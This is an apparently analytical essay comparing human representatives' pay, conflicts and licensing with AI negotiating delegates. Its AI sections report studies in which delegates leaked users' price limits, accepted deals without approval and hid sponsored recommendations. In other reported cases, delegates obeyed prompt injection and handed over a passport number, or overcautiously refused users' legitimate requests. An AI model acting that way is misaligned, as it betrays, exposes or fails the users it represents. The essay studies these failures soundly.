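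Shops could supply the missing enforcement power by refusing to deal with uncertified delegates. But they would then want a say in the standards, and might exclude the delegates that bargain hardest. FIFA and the NCAA both show why an athlete would be wary of giving the other side that influence. A group of users that capped providers' fees could also be accused of price fixing, as FIFA was by agents, and it would lack the antitrust exemption that protects American unions.

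A body that already bargains for its members has a better chance of protecting them. Outside sport, thousands of screenwriters dismissed their agents in 2019 at the direction of the Writers Guild of America, mainly because studios were paying the agencies "packaging fees" for assembling the people behind a show. By early 2021, the major agencies had agreed to give up these fees. Epstein (2020) included copies of the players' unions' rules in a declaration for the dispute. The writers succeeded because the Guild could tell members whom not to hire, and enough of them obeyed to cost the agencies significant income.

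A trade union, a farmers' cooperative or a large employer could try something similar by choosing AI delegates for all its members. If 50,000 members each bring a provider $100 a year, the organisation can threaten to take away $5 million. That should be enough to make the provider accept an audit and a ban on payments from sellers. This would help nurses or farmers who already belong to such an organisation. Ordinary shoppers probably need the help more, but they don't belong to one, and persuading millions of strangers to leave a convenient product together would be much harder than organising a few hundred basketball players.

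## Do AI delegates have the same conflicts as human representatives?

An AI delegate lacks most of the conflicts of interest that human representatives have, because it earns no money and has no better use for its time. Its provider does earn money, so the provider can have nearly all of these conflicts. Delegates also fail their users in ways that benefit neither the delegate nor its provider. In tests, AI models have told the other side the lowest amount their user would accept, agreed to deals without permission, and refused their users' reasonable requests.

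A conflict of interest and a mistake can cost the client the same amount, but they need different remedies. A different commission might change a real estate agent's advice, but it won't stop a chatbot from answering a question it should have ignored. So far, there is more evidence about mistakes than about conflicts.

| Source of conflict | In the AI delegate | In its provider |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and effort | Earns nothing and does not tire | Pays for the computing, so may prefer less work |
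| Impatience to close | Has no income that depends on a deal | Wants a deal if it earns a commission |
| Information advantage | May have market data, but often lacks facts about the user | Knows how the delegate works and may see many users' deals |
| Payment by the other side | Gains nothing, but may follow an instruction to favour a sponsor | Collects the payment |
| Acting for both sides | Can run as separate copies | May hold both users' secrets |
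| Reputation | Has none to lose | Has one, if users can recognise bad service |

### Cheap effort and early deals

A human agent may push for an early deal because she has other uses for her time. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an AI agent gives up nothing else by continuing to negotiate. It can collect many quotes at once and keep trying after repeated failures.

An AI delegate's provider still has to pay for the computing. Suppose a user pays a flat $20 a month, and another hour of haggling over her phone bill would cost the provider 50 cents and save her $30. The provider gets none of the $30, so it has a reason to stop, as a human on a flat fee would. But this conflict is much cheaper to fix than the human's, since the user would gladly pay the 50 cents.

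In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a critique based on American agency law, Cheong, Hua and colleagues warn that a provider could quietly give less computing power to people on cheaper plans. If a user's delegate stopped searching early as a result, she might not know, because she would see the deal she got but not the better one that a longer search would have found.

A delegate has no bills to pay, so it has no personal reason to close quickly. It may still close too readily if its developer trained or selected it for completing tasks, because walking away from a bad deal can look like a failure to finish the job. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a summary of research on bargaining between AI agents, gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The delegate negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the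 phone.

No one paid the delegate to overspend, so this was incompetence. It was also worse in one respect than ordinary pressure from a human agent, because the software could commit the buyer to the extra $400 without having to persuade him.

### Payments from the other side

A shop can't bribe an AI delegate, but it can pay the delegate's provider, which can then tell the delegate what to recommend. Cheong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wu and co-authors of 23 large language models, the AI behind chatbots. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship from users. Models even promoted payday loans when told to in their system prompts, the standing instructions from the company that deploys the model, which users normally can't see.

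The models did this mainly by leaving things out and framing the choice in the sponsor's favour, without explicit lies. This is evidence of steering rather than poor shopping skills, but a model that follows its system prompt is obeying the company that wrote it, so the disloyalty is the company's. The study found that most of the models it tested would follow such instructions, but it doesn't measure how many companies give them.

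A company could steer AI delegates on a much larger scale than human representatives. A brokerage that wants its agents to favour certain homes has to persuade each of them, and some may refuse or warn their clients, whereas an AI provider can affect every user the same day by adding one sentence to a system prompt.

One provider can also easily end up on both sides of a deal. In *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, its Claude models traded employees' belongings and represented every buyer and every seller. A human who represents both sides knows both clients' secrets, but software can run as two separate copies, each with only its own user's instructions, so neither copy needs access to the other user's bargaining limit.

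However, the provider may have both the buyer's and the seller's price limits. If the buyer would pay up to $500 and the seller would accept $400, the provider could nudge the price towards whichever user brought it more business. Anthropic had no such stake in its employees' trades, so the experiment did not test this danger.

In one odd exchange between copies of the same model, a participant had told her delegate that it could buy itself a gift for less than $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls, and the seller's delegate welcomed the idea of the balls going to "a fellow Claude". The human seller might have preferred a counteroffer. Whether delegates bargain less hard when they recognise a copy of themselves is worth testing, though one joke purchase is hardly evidence of a pattern.

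### Would users notice bad service?

AI delegates are easier to monitor than human agents because a provider can record every message its software sends, whereas a seller can't listen to all her agent's phone calls. These records largely solve the problem of hidden action. Hidden information remains a problem, because an inexperienced user can't tell from a full transcript whether a better deal was available.

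Project Deal suggests users are bad at judging this. Each of the 69 employees received a $100 budget and spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The delegates then bargained without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel but carried out the trades from only one, in which the delegates made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In two of the versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. These differences are 12% to 13% of the mean price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

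Participants rated the deals almost identically for fairness, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 was balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants could compare their results from all four markets side by side, which an ordinary user could not do.

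Haiku did worse in Project Deal because it was less capable, not because it had a conflict of interest. But the result weakens the case for relying on a provider's reputation, because a provider that secretly switched its customers to a cheaper model might lose few of them. The stakes were small, though, and people might check the price of a car more carefully. The participants were also volunteers from Anthropic, which made the models and has since released stronger versions of Opus.

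Stanford HAI reports similar gaps from simulated negotiations. Buyers with weaker delegates paid around 2% more than they would have in an even match, while sellers with weaker delegates lost up to 14% of their profit. The seller figure is a share of profit, which can change a lot when the price changes slightly. A shop that buys an item for $80 and sells it for $100 loses 14% of its profit if it cuts the price by $2.80. AI negotiated on both sides, using models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

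Reputation also works differently with opponents. If thousands of claimants used the same AI delegate, an insurer could learn its habits much faster than it learns a lawyer's, and could probably buy access to a copy and practise against it.

### Giving away the user's limit

A delegate can stay within its user's limit and still cost her money by revealing it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests for this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of simulated negotiations that scores delegates separately on five duties from American agency law.

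In a typical scenario, a user might tell her delegate to accept any refund of $200 or more, to ask her before accepting anything from $145 to $200, and never to accept less than $145. The delegate could make offers, share documents, ask the user a question or appeal to a higher level. Separate scripts controlled the other side's offers and the user's answers. Liu created 252 situations, including insurance claims, hospital bills and private sales, and combined each with seven tactics by the other side. The study tested each of 17 models on 1,435 of the resulting scenarios.

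| Duty | What counted as a failure | Failure rate, from best to worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Agreeing to a deal below the user's limit | 1–26% |
| Authority | Accepting a deal or sharing a document without the required approval | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Telling the other side the user's limit | 2–80% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis | 3–33% |
| Candour | Asking the user to approve an amount the other side had not offered | 0–27% |
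| Diligence | Not appealing when an institution refused to move | 25–93% of those cases |

To succeed overall, a model had to reach the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The best model, Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B, succeeded 75% of the time, and the weakest two 6%. A simple program that followed fixed rules succeeded in 92% of scenarios, although Liu wrote it with some inside knowledge of how the test worked. Models that reached more deals also tended to do better overall, but 48% of all agreements involved at least one breach, so a user who knew only that her delegate had reached a deal would not know whether it had followed her instructions.

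In one conversation, an internet company offered a $140 credit. The delegate asked for $165, but added that its client would complain to the authorities if she got less than $145, which was her limit. The company gave her $145.

Liu measured the effect of such remarks by adding one to conversations that had none. The rule-based program normally captured 70% of the gain available to the user. When it also stated the user's limit, it captured none, because the opponent was scripted to offer exactly that limit and refuse to improve on it. In a similar test of two language models, the remark reduced the user's share by about 30% of the available gain in cases where the model reached a deal both with and without it.

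Liu acknowledges that this opponent is harsher than current AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. Real losses could be smaller. But the best language model captured only about a third of the available gain even when nobody forced it to reveal anything, so many of the models were also poor negotiators.

None of the models gained by betraying its user. A real estate agent might hint that her client will take less because she wants a quick sale, but a model that states its user's limit doesn't benefit from a faster sale. Liu's term "loyalty breach" describes a bad outcome, whatever caused it. Changing anyone's pay would not have altered the model's behaviour during these conversations, though it might give a provider more reason to fix the model.

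Some failures occurred because the delegate lost track of its instructions. In 30% of the situations, the user raised her minimum partway through the negotiation. Of the agreements reached after that, 13% met her old minimum but not the new one.

The tactics that worked on the models were also unusual. False deadlines and invented legal limits had almost no effect on the success rate. Prompt injection, in which the other side plants an instruction in its message, lowered the rate by 12 percentage points. In one case, a message posing as an automated compliance check demanded a passport number and home address, and the delegate supplied both. A human lawyer might worry about a false deadline but would probably not obey a command from the opponent.

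Some of these failures are easier to prevent than others. Liu added ordinary code to one model to block commitments the user had not approved. The code stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't prevent disclosures because it didn't check what the model wrote.

The most capable commercial models today might fail much less often than the ones Liu tested. Those were models that anyone can download, none among the largest, and Liu turned off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that some of them can do.

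### Helping whoever is talking

Companies train chatbots to help the person they are talking to. In a negotiation, that person is often the opponent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a woman who is asking $15,000 for her used car but would accept $12,000. A buyer asks her AI delegate for the lowest price she would take, and it tells him.

The researchers tested 13 models on 36 tasks, with three versions of the instructions. Another AI model played the opponent, and two more judged the results. A delegate failed if it revealed a secret, gave in to pressure or refused a reasonable request.

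Nine models failed less than 20% of the time. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed between 54% and 75% of the time, mostly because they were too cautious. They revealed secrets in only 3% of conversations but refused or missed legitimate requests in 67%. For example, a delegate might refuse to summarise its user's own notes because it treats them as confidential. This fails the user but doesn't help her opponent.

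Instructions to be more suspicious could make this worse. When Li and Shi told the models to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims they could not verify, the models sometimes treated their own user that way. In a separate check, the delegate refused nine of 12 requests from users. After the researchers labelled each message to show whom the delegate was talking to, it refused three.

Li and Shi show that several ways of training and instructing models reduced one problem, leaking secrets or refusing too much, but worsened the other. They conclude that this trade-off is structural. But they trained only small models, so a better method or a larger model might still reduce both.

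They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had trained the previous version in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, then found that this had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Without that training, Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to scam and worse at getting good deals. This is a somewhat different trade-off, between the user's interests and honesty. Human negotiators face it too, but with AI, the developer makes the choice for all its users at once.

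There are reasons to be cautious about this study. Li works for Pine AI, which sells a delegate that handles phone disputes, and an AI coding tool ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5 with newer models. It can also be hard to judge whether a refusal was reasonable, although three AI judges agreed in each of 60 clear-cut cases.

People may be harder opponents for AI delegates than other AI models are, since they can build rapport or try unscripted approaches. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked a shop's AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. This was a newsroom stunt, but the journalists used ordinary persuasion.

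Cheong and colleagues compare an AI delegate that obeys someone other than its user to a human representative captured by the other side. A property manager might copy a landlord's key for a tenant because the tenant pays him or because it is convenient. An AI delegate can fail this way without such a motive, because it can't reliably verify who its user is, it handles everyone's messages through the same process, and its training rewards responding to instructions. Cheong and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent.

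### Misunderstanding what the user wants

A delegate that is loyal, discreet and good at bargaining can still buy the wrong thing. In Project Deal, one participant's delegate bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had correctly inferred his taste but had no way to ask whether he needed another.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish failures where the user can't fully describe what she wants from those where the software misinterprets what she says. They expect better models to reduce misinterpretation, but users may still struggle to explain what they want. The remaining problem should vary by task. A home seller mainly needs to explain how she would trade a higher price against a faster sale, but a buyer may care about light, parks, schools and things she has never put into words.

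Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) examined this by having employees at six offices trade books through Claude delegates. After chatting with an employee for about five minutes, each delegate ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with the employee's own. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The delegates traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

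Clients usually try to control a representative by giving instructions, but in Project Deal, telling delegates to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices. People who gave this instruction sold their items for about $6 more, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found no significant effect on selling prices. Buyers who gave this instruction didn't pay less either. The experiment was small enough to have missed a modest benefit.

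Anthropic then reran the book trades dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again made more difference than the instructions. If that holds for other kinds of bargaining, a user's choice of provider will matter more than how she tells the delegate to negotiate, and a provider that changes the model without telling her will have replaced her representative.

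## Can the fee be designed so that the representative wants what the client wants?

A client can give a representative a stronger reason to hold out by paying a large share of any gain above an agreed price. Choosing that price is hard because the representative usually knows more about it than the client. Flat fees avoid this problem, but their results are mixed. Home sellers who used flat-fee brokers got higher prices, while a switch to flat fees for defence lawyers in North Carolina led to more convictions.

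### A fee with a threshold

Suppose a real estate agent can sell a client's home today for $300,000. He could get $310,000 with four more weeks of work, which would cost him $800 in time and expenses. He keeps 1.5% of the price, so waiting would raise his pay by only $150, and he recommends selling today.

Now suppose the client instead offers him $3,500 plus 10% of everything above $290,000. (The example leaves out the buyer's agent and the share that goes to the agent's firm.)

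| | Sell today for $300,000 | Sell in four weeks for $310,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's pay at 1.5% | $4,500 | $4,650 |
| Agent's pay with the threshold | $4,500 | $5,500 |
| The same, after $800 of work | $4,500 | $4,700 |
| Client receives with the threshold | $295,500 | $304,500 |

Selling today pays the agent the same as before, but waiting now pays him $1,000 more, which covers his $800 cost. The client gets $9,000 more but has to pay to keep the house for another month. Levitt and Syverson put the interest on a $200,000 home at roughly $1,000 to $1,500 a month. At that rate, waiting would cost her $1,500 to $2,250, leaving her about $7,000 better off.

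Any share above 8% would have persuaded this agent to wait, since 8% of $10,000 is $800. But paying 10% of the whole price would cost the client $31,000. With the threshold, she pays a high rate only on the last part of the price, which the agent's work can affect.

### Who chooses the threshold?

The agent also advises the client on what her home is worth. If he persuades her to set the threshold at $270,000, he earns $6,500 for the same $300,000 sale. He would gain $1,000 by waiting, so he still has an incentive to work, but his bad advice has cost her $2,000.

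A client who distrusts her agent can make the opposite mistake. If she sets the threshold at $320,000, he earns $3,500 from either sale and has no reason to wait. Levitt and Syverson therefore doubt that sellers could use such fees effectively. They also wonder why more sellers don't hire an independent appraiser, who charges little and has no stake in the sale price. Perhaps appraisers are worse than local agents at valuing homes in the area.

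The client could instead try to make the agent reveal what he knows. *Optimal Contract Design in Residential Brokerage* (Liu and Xie, 2019) models a commission contract that gives the agent a reason to gather information and report it truthfully. For example, suppose only the agent knows whether a home will fetch $300,000 or $340,000. The client offers him either $4,500 plus 2% of everything above $290,000, or $3,000 plus 10% of everything above $310,000. The agent earns more from the first contract if the home will fetch $300,000 and more from the second if it will fetch $340,000, so his choice reveals the price he expects.

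If the home will sell for $300,000, the first contract pays him $4,700 and the second $3,000. If it will sell for $340,000, the first pays $5,500 and the second $6,000. He therefore picks the first contract if he expects the lower price and the second if he expects the higher one, so the client can learn from his choice which price to expect. But she could write these contracts only because she already knew the two possible prices.

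Some Australian agencies offer fees of this kind. DiJones' *What is the average real estate commission?* describes a tiered commission, with a higher percentage for a price above expectations, although a single fixed percentage is more common in Australia. Ray White, another agency, ties any performance bonus to a fixed price target and never to the reserve, the lowest price a seller will accept at auction. If the bonus depended on the reserve, an agent could raise it by talking the seller into a lower reserve. He may still influence the target if he advises the seller before they agree on it.

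A buyer's agent on a percentage commission earns less when the client pays less. In Inman's *Bonus commissions could help buyer brokers avoid conflict of interest* (2014), the property lawyer George Jackson proposes a bonus for buying below a set amount. The bonus could depend on the gap between the asking price and the final price. But sellers choose their asking prices. If two equally good homes each sell for $380,000, a bonus of 10% of the gap pays $500 on the one listed at $385,000 and $3,000 on the one listed at $410,000. The agent would earn the most by showing clients overpriced homes.

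### Agents who keep the whole commission

Agents at RE/MAX, a real estate chain, pay their firm a fixed fee and keep the whole commission instead of splitting it. An agent who would keep 1.5% of the sale price under a split keeps 3%. As their theory had predicted, Munneke and Yavas (2001) found in *Incentives and Performance in Real Estate Brokerage* that these agents got the same prices as traditional agents and took the same time to sell.

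The marginal share may still matter. At 3%, waiting would earn the agent in the example $300, still far less than his $800 of work. The price would have to rise by $26,667 to make the wait worthwhile, compared with $53,333 at 1.5%. Doubling a very small share may leave most decisions unchanged.

The test was also weak. Levitt and Syverson point out that it used little data and that RE/MAX probably attracts unusually productive agents. If those agents are productive because they close sales quickly, this could hide any benefit from the larger share.

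### Flat fees for selling a home

Cunningham, Gerardi and Shen (2022) found that homes listed through flat-fee brokers sold for 1% to 4% more than the average home sold by a full-service agent. Their working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta covers 2.3 million sales in Charlotte, Minneapolis and Houston from 2000 to 2019. Malcolm Gunning, then president of the Real Estate Institute of Australia, had told The New Daily (2018) that a flat fee takes away the agent's incentive to work for the best price, which would suggest lower sale prices.

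The brokers in this study put a home in the shared database for a small fee and do little else. Shen told HousingWire to think of these homes as for sale by owner, and an owner who bargains for herself keeps all of any gain. The study therefore compares having an agent with doing without one, and provides little evidence about how an agent would bargain on a flat fee.

The sellers also chose to do without an agent. Arman Javaherian, co-founder of Homa, a start-up building an AI platform to do the work of a buyer's agent, told HousingWire that they probably already know how to sell a home. Their sales made up only 0.4% to 1.2% of the total in each city, according to the University of Florida's *Do real estate agents provide value?* In some estimates, Cunningham and colleagues compared sales of the same home, but this can't remove differences between its successive owners.

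Unsold homes could also distort the comparison, since flat-fee listings were 6.2% to 10.6% less likely to sell within a year. Suppose that half of 100 homes are worth $310,000 and half $290,000. If all 100 sell, the average price is $300,000. If ten of the cheaper ones fail to sell, the average for the rest rises to about $301,100, a 0.4% premium that doesn't come from better bargaining.

The University of Florida estimates that an owner in Charlotte who sells for $286,000 through a flat-fee broker ends up $19,740 better off than with a full-service agent. This assumes that the agent would have sold the home for 4.3% less. If the whole price difference instead comes from differences in which sellers and homes use flat-fee brokers, she saves only about $8,200 in fees, does the agent's work herself and runs a higher risk of not selling.

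*Real-Estate Agent Commission Structure and Sales Performance* (Gautier, Siegmann and van Vuuren, 2017) comes closer to testing a flat fee. It studied Dutch brokers who charged €400 to €1,300 in advance. These brokers advised on the asking price and negotiated with buyers, but left viewings to the owner. Traditional brokers typically charged about 2% of the price, or nearly €4,000 on an average home, and only if it sold. Both kinds of broker listed homes on the same website.

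Gautier and colleagues compared sales of the same home and found that flat-fee brokers got 2.7% more than traditional brokers. The difference was already there in the asking prices. This fits the brokers' incentives. A traditional broker gains only €100 from an extra €5,000 on the price but loses the whole fee if there is no sale, so he has a reason to recommend a cautious asking price. A broker who has already received his fee doesn't have that reason.

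Skilled sellers might have favoured the cheaper brokers, so Gautier and colleagues checked for this. Early adopters were probably the most sophisticated sellers, but the premium was about the same before 2008 as afterwards. Owners who started with a flat-fee broker and then switched to a traditional one did not get significantly different prices either. These checks make it less likely that differences between sellers explain the premium, though the data contained nothing about the sellers.

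In the Netherlands, as in the American cities, flat-fee listings were less likely to sell, with a Dutch gap of almost six percentage points. Among the Dutch homes that sold, those with flat-fee listings sold about 18% faster, but the advantage practically disappeared after the researchers accounted for unsold homes. Some owners of unsold homes may have sensibly refused a poor offer, and others may have needed more help than the flat-fee service provided.

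### Flat and hourly pay for defence lawyers

American courts appoint lawyers for criminal defendants who can't afford one. Most convictions come from guilty pleas, so much of the lawyer's job is negotiating with the prosecutor. Most states forbid paying a criminal defence lawyer according to the result, so the main choices are hourly and flat fees.

In June 2017, North Carolina told six counties to pay appointed lawyers a flat fee per case instead of an hourly rate. It based the fees on the average hours each type of case had taken, so expected pay was similar. But a lawyer who had earned $75 for each extra hour on a serious felony case now earned nothing more for extra hours.

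*Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) compared the change in these counties with the change in counties that kept hourly pay. Under flat fees, lawyers reported 11% fewer hours and finished cases 25% sooner. They were also 36% more likely to finish a case on the day they first met the client. Defendants became 11% more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. They also became 37% more likely to be jailed, an increase of 4.6 percentage points.

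Lee's study is unusually good evidence that pay affects how well a negotiator serves the client. Counties assigned lawyers in strict rotation, so lawyers could not pick the easy cases, and Lee found no significant change in which lawyers took part. Only six counties used flat fees, so local events could have distorted the results, but the main findings held when Lee compared them with results for randomly chosen groups of counties. The study is still a draft, and a newer version, *Compensation and Incentives in Public Defense*, is in progress.

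South Carolina got a different result from a similar change in 2012, when it began paying $900 a case. Schwall (2017), in *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, found that lawyers reported 48% fewer hours. Some of that drop may not reflect less work, since lawyers paid by the hour have a reason to exaggerate their hours. But lawyers also went to court less often and spent about 30% less time there when they did, and court time is harder to exaggerate because other people can see it. Despite this, the switch had no significant effect on convictions or sentences.

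Perhaps much of the hourly work in South Carolina had been useless to defendants. Another explanation, from Schwall, is that flat-fee lawyers may keep working hard if effort on one case improves their chance of getting the next. North Carolina's rotation gave lawyers less reason to work hard, because a lawyer who met the minimum standard would get the next case anyway.

Whether a lawyer is appointed or hired may matter too. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2018) found that court-appointed lawyers in a large Texas jurisdiction got worse results than privately hired ones, partly because lawyers who took both kinds of case did worse in their appointed ones. Clients who can pay differ in other ways from those who can't, so this is weaker evidence about pay than the North Carolina experiment.

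Flat fees may have worked better for Dutch home sellers than for defendants in North Carolina because the sellers did the work their agents didn't. They hosted their own viewings and had good reason to do it well. A defendant can't investigate the case or judge the prosecutor's offer, so any work the lawyer skips goes undone.

### Why steeper fees stay rare

A steeper fee also makes the agent's income less certain. If a weak market cuts the sale price by $10,000, an agent on 1.5% loses $150, but one who keeps 10% of the price above the threshold loses $1,000. The second agent would probably want higher average pay in return for taking on a risk he can't control.

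A steep fee can even make the agent wait too long, because it rewards him for a higher price but not for a faster sale. Suppose waiting another month would raise the price by $1,500 and take $100 worth of his work. With a 10% fee, he would earn an extra $150, leaving him $50 ahead. The client would receive the other $1,350 but pay at least $1,500 in interest.

Without a threshold, raising the percentage soon costs the client more than it brings in. Shy (2009), in *Real Estate Brokers and Commission*, calculates from a theoretical model that the usual 6% is already above the best rate for a seller when a single agent handles the sale. Clients would often rather lower the percentage, as players' unions do by capping fees, even though this weakens the representative's incentive to bargain.

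The steepest fee would give the intermediary the whole gain. A used-car dealer gets this by buying and reselling the car. Levitt and Syverson thought this would be inefficient for houses because of the cost of holding them. By their figures, three to six months' interest on a $200,000 home would be $3,000 to $9,000, while the premium they found on agents' own homes was about $7,700. Buying the house would also make the agent the owner's opponent, with an incentive to use his better information to pay her less.

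### Three ways to pay for an AI delegate

A delegate's provider can charge users a subscription or a share of what they save, or charge merchants a commission. Some companies combine these methods. OpenAI sells ChatGPT Plus by subscription, and when it introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said merchants would pay a fee on each completed sale. Rocket Money, a budgeting app whose staff negotiate customers' bills, has charged a percentage of the first year's savings.

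| Source of the provider's pay | Closest human evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Flat-fee brokers and defence lawyers | Too little work on each deal |
| Share of savings | Threshold fees and contingency fees | An inflated starting price |
| Commission from merchants | Mortgage brokers and buyers' agents | Steering |

A subscription, like the advance fee paid to Dutch brokers, gives the provider no reason to push for a purchase. But it also gives the provider no direct reward for a better deal, and North Carolina shows what can happen when negotiators earn nothing for extra work. The effect should be smaller for software, because extra haggling costs the provider little. The provider also wants to keep its subscribers, but that may not help much, since people in Anthropic's trading experiment could barely tell good service from bad.

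Charging for computing time would resemble hourly pay. The provider would no longer lose money on long negotiations, but it might profit from prolonging them pointlessly. South Carolina's lawyers halved their reported hours without a detectable change in results, so a longer negotiation isn't necessarily better.

A fee set as a share of savings gives the provider a direct reason to bargain, but like a threshold fee it needs a starting price. Suppose a shop lists a laptop at $1,000 but sells it to everyone for $800. A delegate buys it for $780, and its provider charges 30% of the $220 difference from the list price, which is $66. The user has paid $846 in total. Measured from the $800 selling price, the saving was $20 and the fee would have been $6.

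If merchants pay the provider, it may earn more from a deal that is worse for the client. A 3% commission brings it $3.60 on $120 headphones and $2.40 on an equally good pair at $80. Mortgage brokers had much the same conflict when lenders paid them for higher interest rates.

### Could records make the threshold checkable?

For many purchases, a delegate could take the starting price from a record instead of estimating it. A user's last phone bill shows what she was paying, and a time-stamped record of prices could show what an airline was charging for a seat when the delegate began its search. If the contract names the source of the starting price in advance, the provider can't later choose one that makes its result look better. Human clients rarely have such records, but a computer can easily compare thousands of them.

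Such records are most useful for standard goods with a public price. They are less useful for houses, used cars and legal claims, because there is no recent sale of an identical item to compare. An estimate from similar sales would still give the client a second opinion, but someone other than the provider should choose which sales count as similar.

Even an accurate price can be misleading about savings. A delegate could cut a phone bill from $80 to $50 by moving the user to a plan with half the data. It could also let a discount expire, raising the bill to $100, and then claim credit for bringing it back to $80. To catch both, an auditor would need the final price, the full terms of both plans, and the bills from before the discount ended.

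### Would a ban on varying pay carry over?

The mortgage rule that followed the Dodd-Frank Act bars pay that depends on a loan's terms, apart from the amount borrowed. For shopping delegates, an equivalent rule might require every merchant to pay the delegate's provider the same amount, say $1 per completed purchase. The provider would gain nothing by recommending the $120 headphones over the $80 pair. But it would still earn more if the user bought something than if she bought nothing, and more if the delegate split one order among three shops.

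The exception for loan size would be a bad one to copy. A borrower often knows roughly how much she needs, but a shopper may leave the choice between a cheap product and an expensive one to the delegate. A provider that collected a fixed percentage of the price would have a reason to favour the expensive one.

If the ban were copied word for word, it would also outlaw useful fees. It covers pay that varies in either direction, so a mortgage broker can't earn a bonus for finding a lower rate. A provider that took a share of its user's savings would also break it, because its pay would depend on the price. A better version would ban variable payments from merchants but let users pay more for better results, provided that the starting price used to measure those results came from an independent record.

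A rule for AI delegates would also have to cover more of the company's income than the mortgage rule does. The mortgage rule restricts what brokers and loan officers earn, but a lender that deals directly with borrowers can still profit from a higher rate. A delegate's provider may have other business with the merchants the delegate buys from. A shop could pay the standard $1 per purchase and then buy $10 million of advertising from the provider, on the understanding that its products would appear first. To detect this, a regulator would have to examine everything the provider receives from each merchant.

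## Does licensing make representatives competent and loyal?

In the United States, real estate agents, lawyers, mortgage brokers and financial advisers all need a licence or registration to work. There is little evidence that stricter requirements make people better at these jobs. The evidence on loyalty is almost entirely about financial advisers, and it suggests that ethics exams and records of past misconduct are more useful than general barriers to entry.

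### What a licence can do

Licensing laws cover nearly 30% of American workers, according to Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*. More than 1,100 occupations need a licence in at least one state, including the job of shampooing hair in a salon. The usual justification is that clients can't judge a service before they buy it, so the law guarantees a minimum standard. A licensing system can protect clients in four ways:

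- An exam or required training screens out people who lack skill.
- A background check screens out people with a record of dishonesty.
- A bond provides money for compensation. An insurer promises to pay clients up to a fixed sum if the representative breaks the rules.
- The regulator can take the licence away.

The threat of losing a licence deters fraud only if the licence is valuable enough to its holder. Suppose a broker earns $30,000 a year more than she would in her next-best job, and expects to work for ten more years. Ignoring interest, her licence is worth $300,000 to her. If a fraud would earn her $10,000 but carry a 5% chance of losing the licence, her expected loss is $15,000, and she is better off staying honest. But if new competitors cut her advantage to $10,000 a year, her expected loss falls to $5,000, which is less than she would gain from the fraud.

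Restricted entry can therefore support honesty, but Farronato and colleagues note that almost every study of the question finds that stricter licensing raises wages and prices. They also cite a 1986 model by Shapiro in which licensing benefits some clients at the expense of others. Those who lose might include a seller with a simple flat to sell, who would have been happy with a cheap beginner.

Most researchers who study licensing measure service quality, for example by whether a house sold or how many stars a customer gave. These measures can miss disloyalty. A skilled agent who talks her client into accepting an early offer still sells the house, and the client may well give her five stars.

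### Real estate agents

A real estate licence is easy to get. It takes 30 to 90 hours of classes, an exam that costs $25 to $150 and a fee of $50 to $300 (Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2023). *Heterogeneous Real Estate Agents and the Housing Cycle*, the paper that reports these figures, covers 8.5 million American listings from 2001 to 2014. In a typical year, almost 30% of active agents had had no clients the year before. Half of all listings were with agents who had served 12 clients or fewer.

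Homes listed by agents at the 10th percentile of experience were 10 percentage points less likely to sell than similar homes listed by agents at the 90th. The gap was about 8 points in the housing boom and 12 in the bust, when only half of listings sold.

Experienced agents might choose homes that are easier to sell. To account for this, Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham used the fact that owners often sell through the agent who helped them buy. If that agent has left the business, the owner usually ends up with someone of roughly average experience. Owners who bought through a beginner therefore tend to get a more experienced agent, and those who bought through a veteran tend to get a less experienced one. Estimates based on these changes were smaller, at about 4 points in the boom and 8 in the bust, but clearly different from zero.

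These agents all worked in a licensed occupation, so sellers evidently learn little from a licence about which agent is good. The study included no unlicensed agents for comparison, so it can't show that licences are useless.

The study provides even less evidence about loyalty. Experienced agents set lower asking prices and got slightly lower sale prices, which accounted for roughly a fifth of their advantage in selling homes. A realistic price can save an owner from foreclosure in a falling market, but an agent who wanted a quick commission would also recommend a low price, as Levitt and Syverson's theory predicts.

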